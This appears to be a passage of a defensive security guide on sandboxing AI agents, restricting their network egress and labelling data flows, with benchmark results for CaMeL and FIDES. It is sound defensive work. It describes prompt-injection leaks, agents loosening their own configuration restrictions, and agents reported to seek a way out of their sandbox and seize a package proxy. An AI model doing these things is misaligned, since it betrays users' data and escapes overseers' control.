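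The choice of isolation depends on who wrote the code, what else is on the host, and whether customers share that host. Unless a trusted person has reviewed all the code, including packages, the company should assume that an attacker wrote it. A sandbox that shares the host's kernel is then acceptable only if the company could tolerate losing everything else on that host. Otherwise the code needs at least a microVM. If customers share a host, each should have their own microVM. Customers whose data is too sensitive for shared hardware should each have a separate machine.

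**A developer's laptop** usually holds saved logins, private keys and unreleased code, so by this rule an agent that reads outside content or installs packages belongs in a microVM. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes provide one on a Mac. A developer who finds that too cumbersome still gains a lot from Seatbelt or Sandlock, because an attacker who could have read the keys directly would instead have to exploit a flaw in the kernel or the sandbox policy. Prasakis points out that nobody has properly established how much weaker Seatbelt is than a microVM.

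**A build server** compiles and tests code, and often holds the credentials for publishing it. Each job should run in a new virtual machine, and publishing should happen on a separate one that never runs code from outside contributors. In the TanStack compromise, the release process was not sufficiently separate from builds that outsiders could influence, and the attackers published their versions through the project's own release system.

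**A service with many customers** needs a microVM for each customer's session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) offers gVisor and Kata as alternatives for code that agents generate on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and regards gVisor as an intermediate measure. NVIDIA's position seems better when customers may be hostile, because a flaw in the host kernel could expose every customer at once. gVisor is a reasonable fallback where the cloud machines cannot run microVMs.

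The repair agent falls under the same rule as the build server, so it should test each fix in a new microVM that holds only a copy of the code.

### Settings that matter as much as the type

The mandatory controls in NVIDIA's advice are limits on outside connections, a ban on writing outside the project folder, and a ban on changing configuration files. Virtualisation is only recommended. A poorly configured microVM can be less safe than a well-configured process.

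**File access** should cover the project folder and little else. Many sandboxes mount a host folder, which makes it available inside the sandbox, where any changes also alter the original files. SideKernel automatically mounts whatever folder the user starts it from. Prasakis accepts the risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything there, because coding agents already have that access when they run outside a sandbox. But a user who starts SideKernel from the home folder exposes every document and key in that folder. Giving the agent a copy of the project folder is safer for risky tasks.

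**Control sockets** should stay out of the sandbox. Docker and similar systems accept commands through a file called a socket. Developers sometimes mount the socket in the sandbox so that an agent can build containers, but any code that can write to it can make the host start a container with access to all the host's files. An agent that must build containers can use a second copy of Docker inside its own microVM. Podala Narasimha also rules out privileged containers and mounts of host folders, which he calls the most direct routes from a compromised container to its host.

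**Configuration files** need protection even inside the project folder. A project can contain settings that control which commands a coding agent is allowed to run, or which scripts run at certain moments. An agent that can edit those settings can loosen its own restrictions. NVIDIA advises that only a person should change such files, by hand, and that the agent should not be able to ask for permission to change them.

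**Resource limits** stop runaway code from exhausting the host. Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox allows one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. Sandlock's supervisor enforces limits by counting a program's requests. This works for buggy code, but Wang and Zheng say control groups are stronger against a deliberate attack.

Giving each sandbox **a short life** limits what an attacker can find or leave behind. NVIDIA warns that old sandboxes accumulate passwords, code from earlier projects and forgotten tools. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it regularly, for example once a week. One sandbox per session is the better default, because an attacker who gets into a weekly sandbox on Monday could still be there to read Friday's work. The malicious npm packages that Help Net Security described usually waited 48 to 96 hours before the second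 stage of their attack, by which time a session's sandbox would be gone. But they began stealing some data within seconds, so secrets are not safe even in a short-lived sandbox.

New sandboxes are slow to start mainly when they have to load packages and data. *Readie* (2026) reduces the delay by saving a snapshot of a sandbox's memory with the packages already loaded, then starting other sandboxes from that snapshot. The company should take the snapshot before the agent begins work, because a later snapshot could preserve an attacker's changes. SideKernel's "save" command carries this risk because it carries over whatever the user or agent has installed into future sessions.

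The harness should also refuse to run code if the sandbox fails to start.

### Files that leave the sandbox

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, but it doesn't restrict what other programs do with the files that program writes. Suppose an agent inside a flawless microVM changes a project's settings. The developer then opens the project folder in an editor outside the microVM, and the editor reads the settings and runs a script named in them. The script runs with the developer's full privileges, even though the agent never escaped the microVM. The editor is a confused deputy because it uses the developer's authority to carry out the agent's instructions.

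*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes this type of weakness in leading coding agents, where a program outside the sandbox reads and trusts the agent's output. Ordinary malware exploits the same trust. The packages Help Net Security described changed the settings of AI coding assistants and added a script to Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. The malware in the TanStack campaign altered Claude Code and a popular editor so that the malware would run again each time either program started.

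The best fix is to copy only what the task requires out of the isolated environment, in a form that other programs won't run automatically. For the repair agent, this is a list of changed lines, which the company applies to a clean copy of the code. Git doesn't track the scripts it runs automatically, so the list omits them, while a copy of the whole folder would include them. A check should also reject any change to settings or build scripts that the task did not require.

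Sandlock supports this kind of review. It can hold a program's file changes in a separate layer and show them to the user, who then accepts or discards them. The review depends on how carefully the user checks the changes, and users may skim a long list. Automatic rules about which files may change are more dependable.

NVIDIA instead suggests running the editor and all its helper programs inside the sandbox too, so that no program with wider privileges opens the files during the session. This protects the laptop, but the finished code is still untrusted when it eventually leaves the sandbox. The build server should therefore test it in a sandbox as well.

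### Whether strong isolation is enough

Isolation arguably comes first because the other controls depend on it. Code that escapes to the host may be able to switch off the connection rules, read keys stored outside the sandbox, or alter the logs. *Caging the Agents* argues that under gVisor, even an agent manipulated into running malicious commands cannot reach other containers or take over the host. This is correct as long as gVisor itself has not been breached.

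But a sandbox protects only what is outside it, and agents are useful largely because of what their owners let inside. In an example from UT Austin, an agent reviewing a stranger's code and running its tests encounters a hidden instruction to upload the user's private key. Limiting file access stops the agent from reading the key, and limiting connections stops it from sending the key. A microVM does neither if the key is readable inside it and the network is open. Pirch and colleagues studied four agents and similarly concluded that established operating-system techniques can fix many of the weaknesses, but that some of the things agents do remain insecure by design.

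Replacing a container with a microVM would not change the repair agent's estimated loss of $5.28 million a year, because that estimate already assumes that nobody escapes the sandbox.

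## Restricting where that code can connect

Hijackings of the fully privileged repair agent would cost $5.28 million a year, including $4.8 million from disclosed customer records. An attacker gains nothing from those records until they leave the company's systems, so limiting where the sandbox can connect, known as egress control, could prevent much of that loss even after a hijacking succeeds. Egress control would not prevent the other $480,000, which comes from outages, because a bad deployment can cause an outage without any outside connection.

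If outbound traffic is unrestricted, hijacked code can leak data without escaping its microVM. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) points out that the code can also probe the company's internal network or attack other organisations. Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes with a built-in firewall, but NVIDIA shares the concern and adds that an outbound connection can carry an attacker's commands back in. An attacker who planted one sentence in a bug report could then explore the sandbox directly and adapt to what they found. If the code cannot connect to anything, the attacker has to guess in advance what the code will find and gets nothing back, so the company loses one task and the time spent investigating.

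### A default-deny design

A default-deny design blocks every outbound connection except those the company has approved. The company first removes the sandbox's direct route to the internet and sends all traffic through one proxy, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox. Many programs can be set to use a proxy, but hostile code can ignore that setting. In Vercel's design, the host machine redirects connections to a firewall that code inside the microVM cannot switch off, even with full control of the microVM. The rules should cover both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and IPv6, or one of them may remain open.

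The company then gives the proxy a short list of approved destinations. An empty list should block everything, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that Anthropic's sandbox runtime did not properly enforce its network block when the policy named no approved domains. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. A company can guard against such errors by having each new sandbox try to reach an unlisted address and start work only if the attempt fails.

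The list also has to cover lookups in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which programs use to find a site's numerical address before connecting. A lookup can itself pass text to an outside server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Docker Sandboxes applied its list to web traffic but not to lookups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes the same gap in an Amazon service that runs agents' code, where lookups still worked even though network access was listed as off. Amazon considered this intended behaviour and changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), Amazon advises customers who want complete isolation to run the service in a private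 network and filter lookups with a DNS firewall. Anyone buying a sandbox should therefore ask whether "no network access" also blocks lookups.

Internal networks need blocking too, because many company servers trust any machine that can reach them. The cloud metadata service also needs blocking. It is an internal address where a rented machine can fetch information about itself, often including temporary keys to other cloud services. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that an older version of this service exposed the temporary keys of agents on Amazon's AgentCore platform. Amazon moved AgentCore to a stricter version by February 2026, but the keys' excessive permissions remained until at least September. If the agent needs one internal service, the company can allow that address and keep the rest of the network blocked.

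The proxy should log each refusal with the task and the destination. A refused connection may be the first sign that an agent has been hijacked or is exceeding its scope. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents began looking for a way out in July 2026 after getting stuck on their task. Stopping the task after several unexplained refusals is safer than letting the agent keep trying.

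When a person is present, NVIDIA suggests asking them before the agent connects to a destination that isn't on the approved list. It also suggests a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that no user can override. The person should approve each connection separately, because a stored approval could later let an attacker through. A good approved list keeps these requests rare enough that people still read them. The repair agent works unattended, so its proxy should refuse any connection that isn't on the list.

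### What each kind of filter can check

A proxy can filter connections by address, by domain name or by the full request:

| Filter | What it checks | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | The destination's numerical address and port | Which of several sites at a shared address the program wants | Little processing, but frequent updates when services change address |
| Domain name | The site name a program announces when it opens an encrypted connection | Everything inside the encrypted request, including whether it uploads data | Little processing and no decryption |
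| Full request | The page or function requested, the type of request and its contents | Data disguised inside a permitted request, and what the destination does with it | Decryption, an extra certificate in each sandbox, and a proxy that handles readable secrets |

IP address rules suit private services with fixed addresses and work for any kind of traffic, but they can undo domain name rules. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation warns that the firewall applies the two independently, so a broad approved address range lets traffic through even to domains that aren't approved. A policy that lists only address ranges also leaves DNS lookups unrestricted.

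Rules based on domain names are a sensible default for public services. But when several sites share the same servers, the domain name a connection announces does not prove which site the connection will reach, so Vercel recommends approving specific names that serve a single purpose. These rules also cannot filter unencrypted web traffic.

To inspect a full request, the proxy has to decrypt it and then encrypt it again, so the sandbox must trust certificates that the proxy issues in place of the real sites' certificates. Cloudflare (2026), which sells a similar product, creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, so a key stolen from one should not expose another's traffic. Some programs accept only a site's original certificate and will fail. Vercel limits the disruption by decrypting traffic only for sites that have rules about individual requests. A rule that selects certain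 requests for special handling does not block other requests, which still reach the approved site unless a final rule rejects them.

### The repair agent's three destinations

The repair agent needs a package registry, a code host and a model provider.

The agent needs only read access to **the package registry**, since it never publishes packages. The company should replace the public registry with an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages. If the model invents a package name, the installation fails because the mirror has no such package. The company can also hold back new versions for a week, which gives others time to discover a compromised release even if its signature is valid. This also delays security fixes, so engineers need a way to admit urgent ones.

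A separate job should copy packages into the mirror on the company's schedule. Some mirrors fetch a missing package from the public registry whenever a client requests it, so code in a sandbox could make the mirror contact the internet.

The agent also needs only read access to **the code host**, and only to one project, because its fix leaves the sandbox as a list of changed lines. A rule that allows connections by site name cannot enforce this limit. Anyone can open an account on a public code host and store files there, so approving the site's name also approves uploads to an attacker's account. Data can leave the same way through any approved site that accepts uploads, including file-sharing services and cloud storage.

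Full request inspection can limit the agent to downloading from one project. The rule has to identify Git's download function specifically, because a ban on all requests that submit data would also block Git downloads, which send some data to the server. It is simpler to copy the code into the microVM before the agent starts and leave the code host off the list.

Connections to **the model provider** cannot be read-only, because every request to a model uploads text. If the harness runs outside the microVM, it can contact the provider itself, and the code inside needs no connection to the provider. But many coding agents run the harness and the code in the same sandbox. The proxy should then permit only model requests and replace any key the code supplies with the company's own, so that the code cannot send text to an attacker's account at the same provider.

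With the code copied in and the harness outside, the microVM's list has one entry, the internal mirror.

### When an approved service is the weak point

Even a short list of approved services is risky if an agent can take over one of them. GitLab argues that the agent would then gain all of that service's connections. OpenAI's isolated agents could reach a package proxy, which relayed downloads from public registries and had access to the whole internet. The agents took control of the proxy within about an hour. Patching promptly would not have stopped them, because they used flaws that nobody had reported.

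GitLab's remedies work even when the flaw is unknown. The company should block the service's administrative functions, which clients that only download packages never need, and restrict the service's own outbound connections to the registries it serves. It can restrict the repair agent's mirror further, because the server the sandbox connects to needs no internet connection if a separate machine collects the packages.

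Package traffic is fairly easy to monitor because most of it follows the same pattern of short connections and small, successful downloads. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative function. It also advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

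An approved service can leak data even if nobody takes it over. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the network filter in Vercel Sandbox relied on the assumption that data sent to an approved server goes no further, and researchers at the security start-up AIR disproved this in October 2026. Smalley reported no fix as of 13 October. AIR said that Vercel needed time to find one, and Vercel had not responded to a request for comment.

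### Links and images that load by themselves

Rules on a sandbox cover only the sandbox's own traffic, but an agent's output can make other programs connect to outside servers. Suppose a hidden instruction leads the repair agent to put an image in its summary for an engineer, and the image's web address contains a customer's details. When the engineer opens the summary, her browser requests the image without her clicking anything, which sends the details to whoever runs the server at that address. Chat applications that fetch a preview of each link create the same problem.

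The most dependable fix is to prevent the program that displays the agent's output from loading outside images or previews. The program can also show a link's full address before a person opens it, though few people would notice a customer number in a long address. Allowing only a list of reputable sites helps less, because a site on the list may redirect visitors elsewhere.

Some developers have built link-safety systems that check a link's complete address against an index of public web addresses, collected by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent probably did not compose it to carry private data, so the system fetches it automatically. Otherwise the system asks the user or refuses. It has to repeat the check for each redirect.

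A public page can pass the check and still contain hidden instructions, and the index will lack many legitimate private links, such as an invitation to a shared document. The repair agent can avoid the problem by writing a plain-text summary with no active links, which is enough for an engineer to review a fix.

### What the rules cost, and when to allow no network

Strict rules break builds when a package downloads extra files from another site during installation, or when a site redirects a download to a host that is not on the list. Builds also fail when a project needs a version that the mirror does not have.

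Suppose, again with invented figures, that blocked connections interrupt 2% of the repair agent's 24,000 yearly tasks, and that each interruption takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour. The 480 interruptions would cost the company $9,600 a year, or an average of 40 cents per task, before the cost of running the mirror. If the agent can read all the customer records, preventing 0.2% of the expected $4.8 million in losses would cover that $9,600.

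A company can reduce the interruptions by logging the connections made by builds it already trusts, then reviewing that log to draw up the list. It should not compile the list from the agent's own traffic, which might include connections to an attacker's server. It should also review the list whenever the software around the agent changes. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that changes to third-party add-ons for Docker Sandboxes could send keys to unapproved destinations without new approval, until Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026.

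An agent should have no network access when the company can supply everything the task needs in advance, especially if the agent will combine private data with untrusted content. Vercel allows unrestricted internet access by default, so customers have to choose the setting that blocks all traffic, including DNS lookups.

Many tasks need a connection only at the start. Tuttle suggests installing packages during a trusted setup stage and removing access to the registry before generated code runs. But a malicious package could leave behind a program that waits for data, so the company should add private data only after closing the connection, and should not reopen it. Tuttle's workflow allows a brief connection at the end to send out results, which such a program could use to send out the private data. It is safer for the harness to collect the results from outside.

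The repair agent would install packages from the mirror, cut the connection and then run the tests. An agent that has to browse the web throughout its task needs to stay connected, so its sandbox should hold no private data.

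## Limiting what sensitive data the agent can read and release

Even with the microVM's network cut off, the repair agent can still leak data through its ordinary work, because its harness runs outside the microVM. The harness looks up customers, sends text to a model provider and posts replies on the public bug page. The company has to limit which customer data the agent reads and control where that data can go.

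### What the agent need not see

The repair agent needs error messages and software versions to see what went wrong for a customer, but it doesn't need names, addresses or card numbers. The company can replace general database access with a tool that returns only the necessary fields. For some questions, the tool can return a count instead of individual records, for example when the agent needs to know how many customers a bug affected.

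**Row limits** restrict a query to the customer whose request the agent is handling. The database should apply the limit, using an identity that the harness takes from the customer's login. If the model supplied the customer number, a hidden instruction could make it supply someone else's. The repair agent is a harder case because its requests come from strangers. A program outside the model can match the reported error against the company's logs and release only the records of customers who had that error. An attacker could still name a very common error, so the agent also needs a cap on how many records it can receive.

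**Masking** replaces a sensitive value with a safer one, such as the last four digits of a card number. A random code that always stands for the same customer lets the agent see that two errors affected the same person without learning who. Masking should happen before the data reaches the harness. Free-text fields need particular care because customers type addresses and card numbers into support messages.

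**Record caps** limit how much data one failure can expose. Suppose the company allows the repair agent 5 records per session and 200 per day across all sessions. The agent handles about 66 tasks a day, so the daily cap allows an average of about three records per task. At the earlier figure of $100 a record, a hijacked session would cost at most $500 in disclosed records instead of $4 million. With 1.2 hijackings a year, the expected annual loss from disclosure would fall from $4.8 million to $600.

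The daily cap limits an attacker who hijacks many sessions at once to copying $20,000 worth of records a day, so copying all 40,000 records would take 200 days. The service that answers the queries should keep the count, since code in the sandbox could reset a counter stored there. Caps do little to stop an attacker who wants one particular person's record.

**Browsing without a logged-in account**, in a fresh browser profile, limits the agent to public pages. An agent that uses its owner's saved logins can read whatever each site shows the owner. If a task requires an account, the company can create one with access only to what the task needs.

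### Who holds the data afterwards

The harness resends the whole message list at every step, so a record that the agent reads at step 3 of a 20-step task goes to the model provider in 17 later requests. Copies also end up in logs, stored memory and the agent's replies.

| Where the data goes | Who holds it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Message list | Whoever runs the harness | Delete the list after the task |
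| Prompts and model replies | The model provider, for as long as its contract allows | Mask fields, negotiate short retention, or run a model itself |
| Logs | The company, and often an outside monitoring service | Log the record's number instead of its contents |
| Memory kept between tasks | The company or the agent's vendor | Separate it by customer and set an expiry date |
| Emails and public replies | Everyone who receives them | Check the contents and recipients before sending |

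Logging record numbers rather than contents lets investigators work out what leaked without keeping a second copy of it. Memory carries an extra risk, because the agent could save an instruction from a stranger's bug report and weeks later treat it as the company's own note. The harness therefore needs to store each memory's source with its text.

If the whole agent runs on a provider's servers, a company using it may not see data leave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that could leak data this way. The outbound requests came from OpenAI's side, so a customer's network logs might not have shown them. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

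### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control determines whether a particular email may contain a particular record, which limits on reading do not. It labels data by source and secrecy, and checks the labels before the agent uses or sends the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides the work into three steps: labelling each item as it enters, carrying the labels over to anything derived from it, and checking them before each tool call. Ordinary software does all three, so text that changes the model's behaviour cannot change a label.

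Each item has two labels. The trust label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the secrecy label is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). A combined item takes the stricter label of each kind. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this operation as a join, ⊔:

**T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H**

A secrecy label can also be a list of the people who may read the item. The join of two labels is then the set of people on both lists, because only someone who may read both sources may read text made from them.

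In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the harness will not send it to Marco without asking Alex first. Labels can also catch careless disclosures like this one, where nobody has attacked the agent.

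A language model combines everything in its prompt, and the harness cannot reliably detect which passages influenced an output. The simplest safe approach is to give each output the strictest labels of anything the model has read so far in the task. This combined label, updated as the model reads more, is called the context label.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic checks on tool calls:

- **The trust check** allows a consequential call, such as sending an email or changing a file, only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
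- **The secrecy check** allows a call that sends out data only if every recipient may read that data.

The secrecy check limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but alone it does not prevent the hijacking. The trust check alone lets the agent send secret data if it decided to do so in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended this. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a sending tool run if it passes either check. That reduces interruptions, but an agent that has read only trusted data could still mail a record to the wrong customer. For customer records, the company should require the secrecy check every time.

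### Which check stops the stolen records

Suppose a bug report contains a hidden instruction to mail customer records to an outsider. The repair agent's labels would change as follows:

| Step | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent receives the company's instruction to fix reported bugs | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | No check needed |
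| 2. It reads the bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed, because reading changes nothing |
| 3. It looks up affected customers | Trusted, secret (support staff only) | Untrusted, secret | Allowed, within the record cap |
| 4. It requests an email of the records to the outsider | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret | Refused |

The email fails both checks at step 4. It fails the trust check because the model chose to send it after reading a stranger's text, and it fails the secrecy check because the outsider is not on the list of readers. The secrecy check would still block the email if an engineer had wrongly marked the report as trusted. If the hidden instruction had been to delete a file, the trust check would block the deletion, even though no secret was involved.

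EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, shows why the secrecy check matters. Copilot can read a company's mail and documents, and *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that an outside attacker could obtain sensitive data from it without the user clicking anything. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions and a list of approved web domains, but it did not check the secrecy of the data in an answer against every outside request the answer could trigger. Such a check would have refused the request that leaked the data, because the recipient had no right to read it.

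The check has to cover approved domains too, because data could leave through one that Microsoft had approved. Microsoft's later proposal for labels treats a link as a public channel when its host is not on an approved list, and that rule might have been too narrow here. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft fixed the service itself and reported no known exploitation against customers.

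Labels also block legitimate work. After step 2, the repair agent cannot deploy a fix, because its context is untrusted. After step 3, it cannot post even a harmless reply on the public bug page, because its context is secret. Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

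1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program specifies that the answer must have the format of an email address.
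4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is as untrusted as the email itself.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient. If it does not recognise the address, it can ask the user.

A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. But it could make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The earlier Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separated the two models in the same way but did not track where values came from, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and the policies use those tags.

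The separation can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a company could run a small quarantined model on its own machines. The outside provider of the privileged model would then see the user's request but none of the email.

Because the whole plan exists before anything runs, software can inspect it first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates a CaMeL program into a model of its possible paths and checks them against rules about the order of actions, such as a rule that the agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of that path and prompts it for a new plan. CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans because it allows for more repetitions of a loop than would ever happen.

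### FIDES chooses one step at a time

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planning model chooses each action after seeing the previous result, as in an ordinary agent, so it does not need a complete plan. When a result would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the contents itself, but the context label then becomes stricter and the policy may block later calls.

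FIDES can also limit how much information an answer contains. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, which is too little to convey an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model act on that answer. A second query then copies the meeting's details into the calendar tool without showing them to the planning model.

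An attacker could still make that yes-or-no answer wrong or put a false time in the calendar, because the quarantined model is as easy to deceive as any other. Both systems limit only what its answer can affect.

### What the defences cost

Both systems were first tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent built on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it:

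| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent completes about 82% of tasks without checks and 41% with them, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. FIDES completes about 52%. In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the unchecked agent and none against FIDES with its policies. Hiding data in variables did not stop every attack by itself, since 21 succeeded when the researchers switched the policies off.

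The zero needs some caution because Costa and colleagues marked every field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted, which guaranteed that the labels were right. A company labelling its own data will miss some untrusted fields.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found larger losses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They set no data policies, which could only have blocked more calls. *MetaPermit* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that CaMeL with the MiniMax-M2.7 model often retrieved the right information but stopped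 before finishing the user's task.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL also uses more computing, with 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo's median task. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES's extra queries also add delay and tokens, and that they had not tried to make FIDES efficient.

AgentDojo may be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences built on GPT-4o with tasks that change more as the agent works, and the defended agents completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent did. AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming less effective. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence in a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for groups of agents. They warn that this does not make the model immune, since attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

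### Counting human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of defended and undefended agents would count the tasks each completes without human help, rather than all the tasks each completes. They say that, in practice, companies require a person to approve every message an undefended agent sends and every file change it makes.

Labels let agents complete more tasks without human approval. With the o3-mini model on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without it. FIDES completed 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, a successor that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, completed 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks in total (73.2%,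 compared with 75.7%).

This argument is persuasive for a company whose staff would otherwise have to approve everything, but less so if the alternative is an agent with no access to sensitive data. The measurements also depend on people approving correctly, and a model can pass the label check even if it has misunderstood its task.

PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by asking the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user then has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it also endorses any instructions hidden in it.

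### Where labels fall short

**Labels can spread until they restrict everything.** An agent that reads many sources soon has a context labeled both untrusted and secret, and every file it writes inherits those labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses labels that measure how much of a source an output contains, so an output that draws little from a restricted source could carry a less restrictive label. Measured labels would make the check rely partly on estimates, so they suit low-value data better than customer records. The paper also suggests that a valid signature on a tool's documentation could justify trusting the documentation more.

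**Someone has to approve releases.** A support agent has to tell customers about their own accounts, so it must release some secret data. Rules can cover routine cases, such as sending a customer their own invoice. Kolluri and colleagues don't let users lower an item's secrecy in general, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the occasion. They ask for approval of the individual call instead. Microsoft suggests that the request should show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access, which gives the approver something specific to check.

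**Labels and policies can be wrong.** Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Microsoft's labels for GitHub mark files and issues from private projects as trusted, so text that an employee copies from a stranger's message into a private issue would become trusted too. The tools are also new. Microsoft (2026) released FIDES in its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. FIDES support in the GitHub Copilot command-line interface is also experimental and does not yet cover every tool.

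**An agent's actions can leak data indirectly.** Suppose an agent posts a reply only if a customer has a certain medical condition. Anyone watching can tell whether the customer has the condition, even if the reply contains nothing secret. Such leaks can add up, since sixteen yes-or-no signals are enough to identify any one of 40,000 customers (2¹⁶ is 65,536). FIDES does not prevent these leaks. Costa and colleagues consider a full ban impractical, because an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no publicly visible action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee that covers the agent's choice of actions as well as the data it sends, but not information revealed by whether a program finishes.

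**Labels can disappear between agents.** Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents that each ran CaMeL. When one agent included text from a database in its request to another, the second agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and followed the instructions an attacker had planted in that text. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, keeps the labels attached to the data, and rejects any instruction that contains tool output. The average attack success rate fell from 0.2% to zero, and task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

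**Data policies are hard to apply to mouse clicks.** A policy can treat sending an email differently from reading one, but a click may do either. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, but leaves out data policies because a click carries too little information to apply them. The adapted system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance, counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. A false element on the screen could still lead the agent down a harmful path that its own plan allowed.

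**Some plans depend on untrusted text.** Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The policy blocked the resulting payments, as its designers intended. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, but only 5% of the workspace tasks. A company can estimate how much labels would limit its own agent by sorting the agent's tasks by whether they depend on data in this way.

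The repair agent's work includes both kinds of task. Looking up customers by error code follows the same steps whatever the report contains, so the company can fix that plan in advance and keep the customer records away from the model that reads the report. But every step of writing the fix depends on the report, so any accurate label would mark the finished code as untrusted, and an engineer has to review the code before that label can change.

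## Giving the agent an identity without handing it secrets

The repair agent's cap of 5 customer records per session works only if the service that answers its queries can identify the agent that sent them. The agent therefore needs an identity, meaning a name that other systems can verify, and a credential to prove it. The credential may be a password, a key (a long secret string that a program uses like a password) or a token (a signed pass that usually expires). An attacker who copies the credential may be able to act as the agent from their own machine, where the company's sandbox and connection rules do not apply.

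### Why a borrowed login is a poor identity

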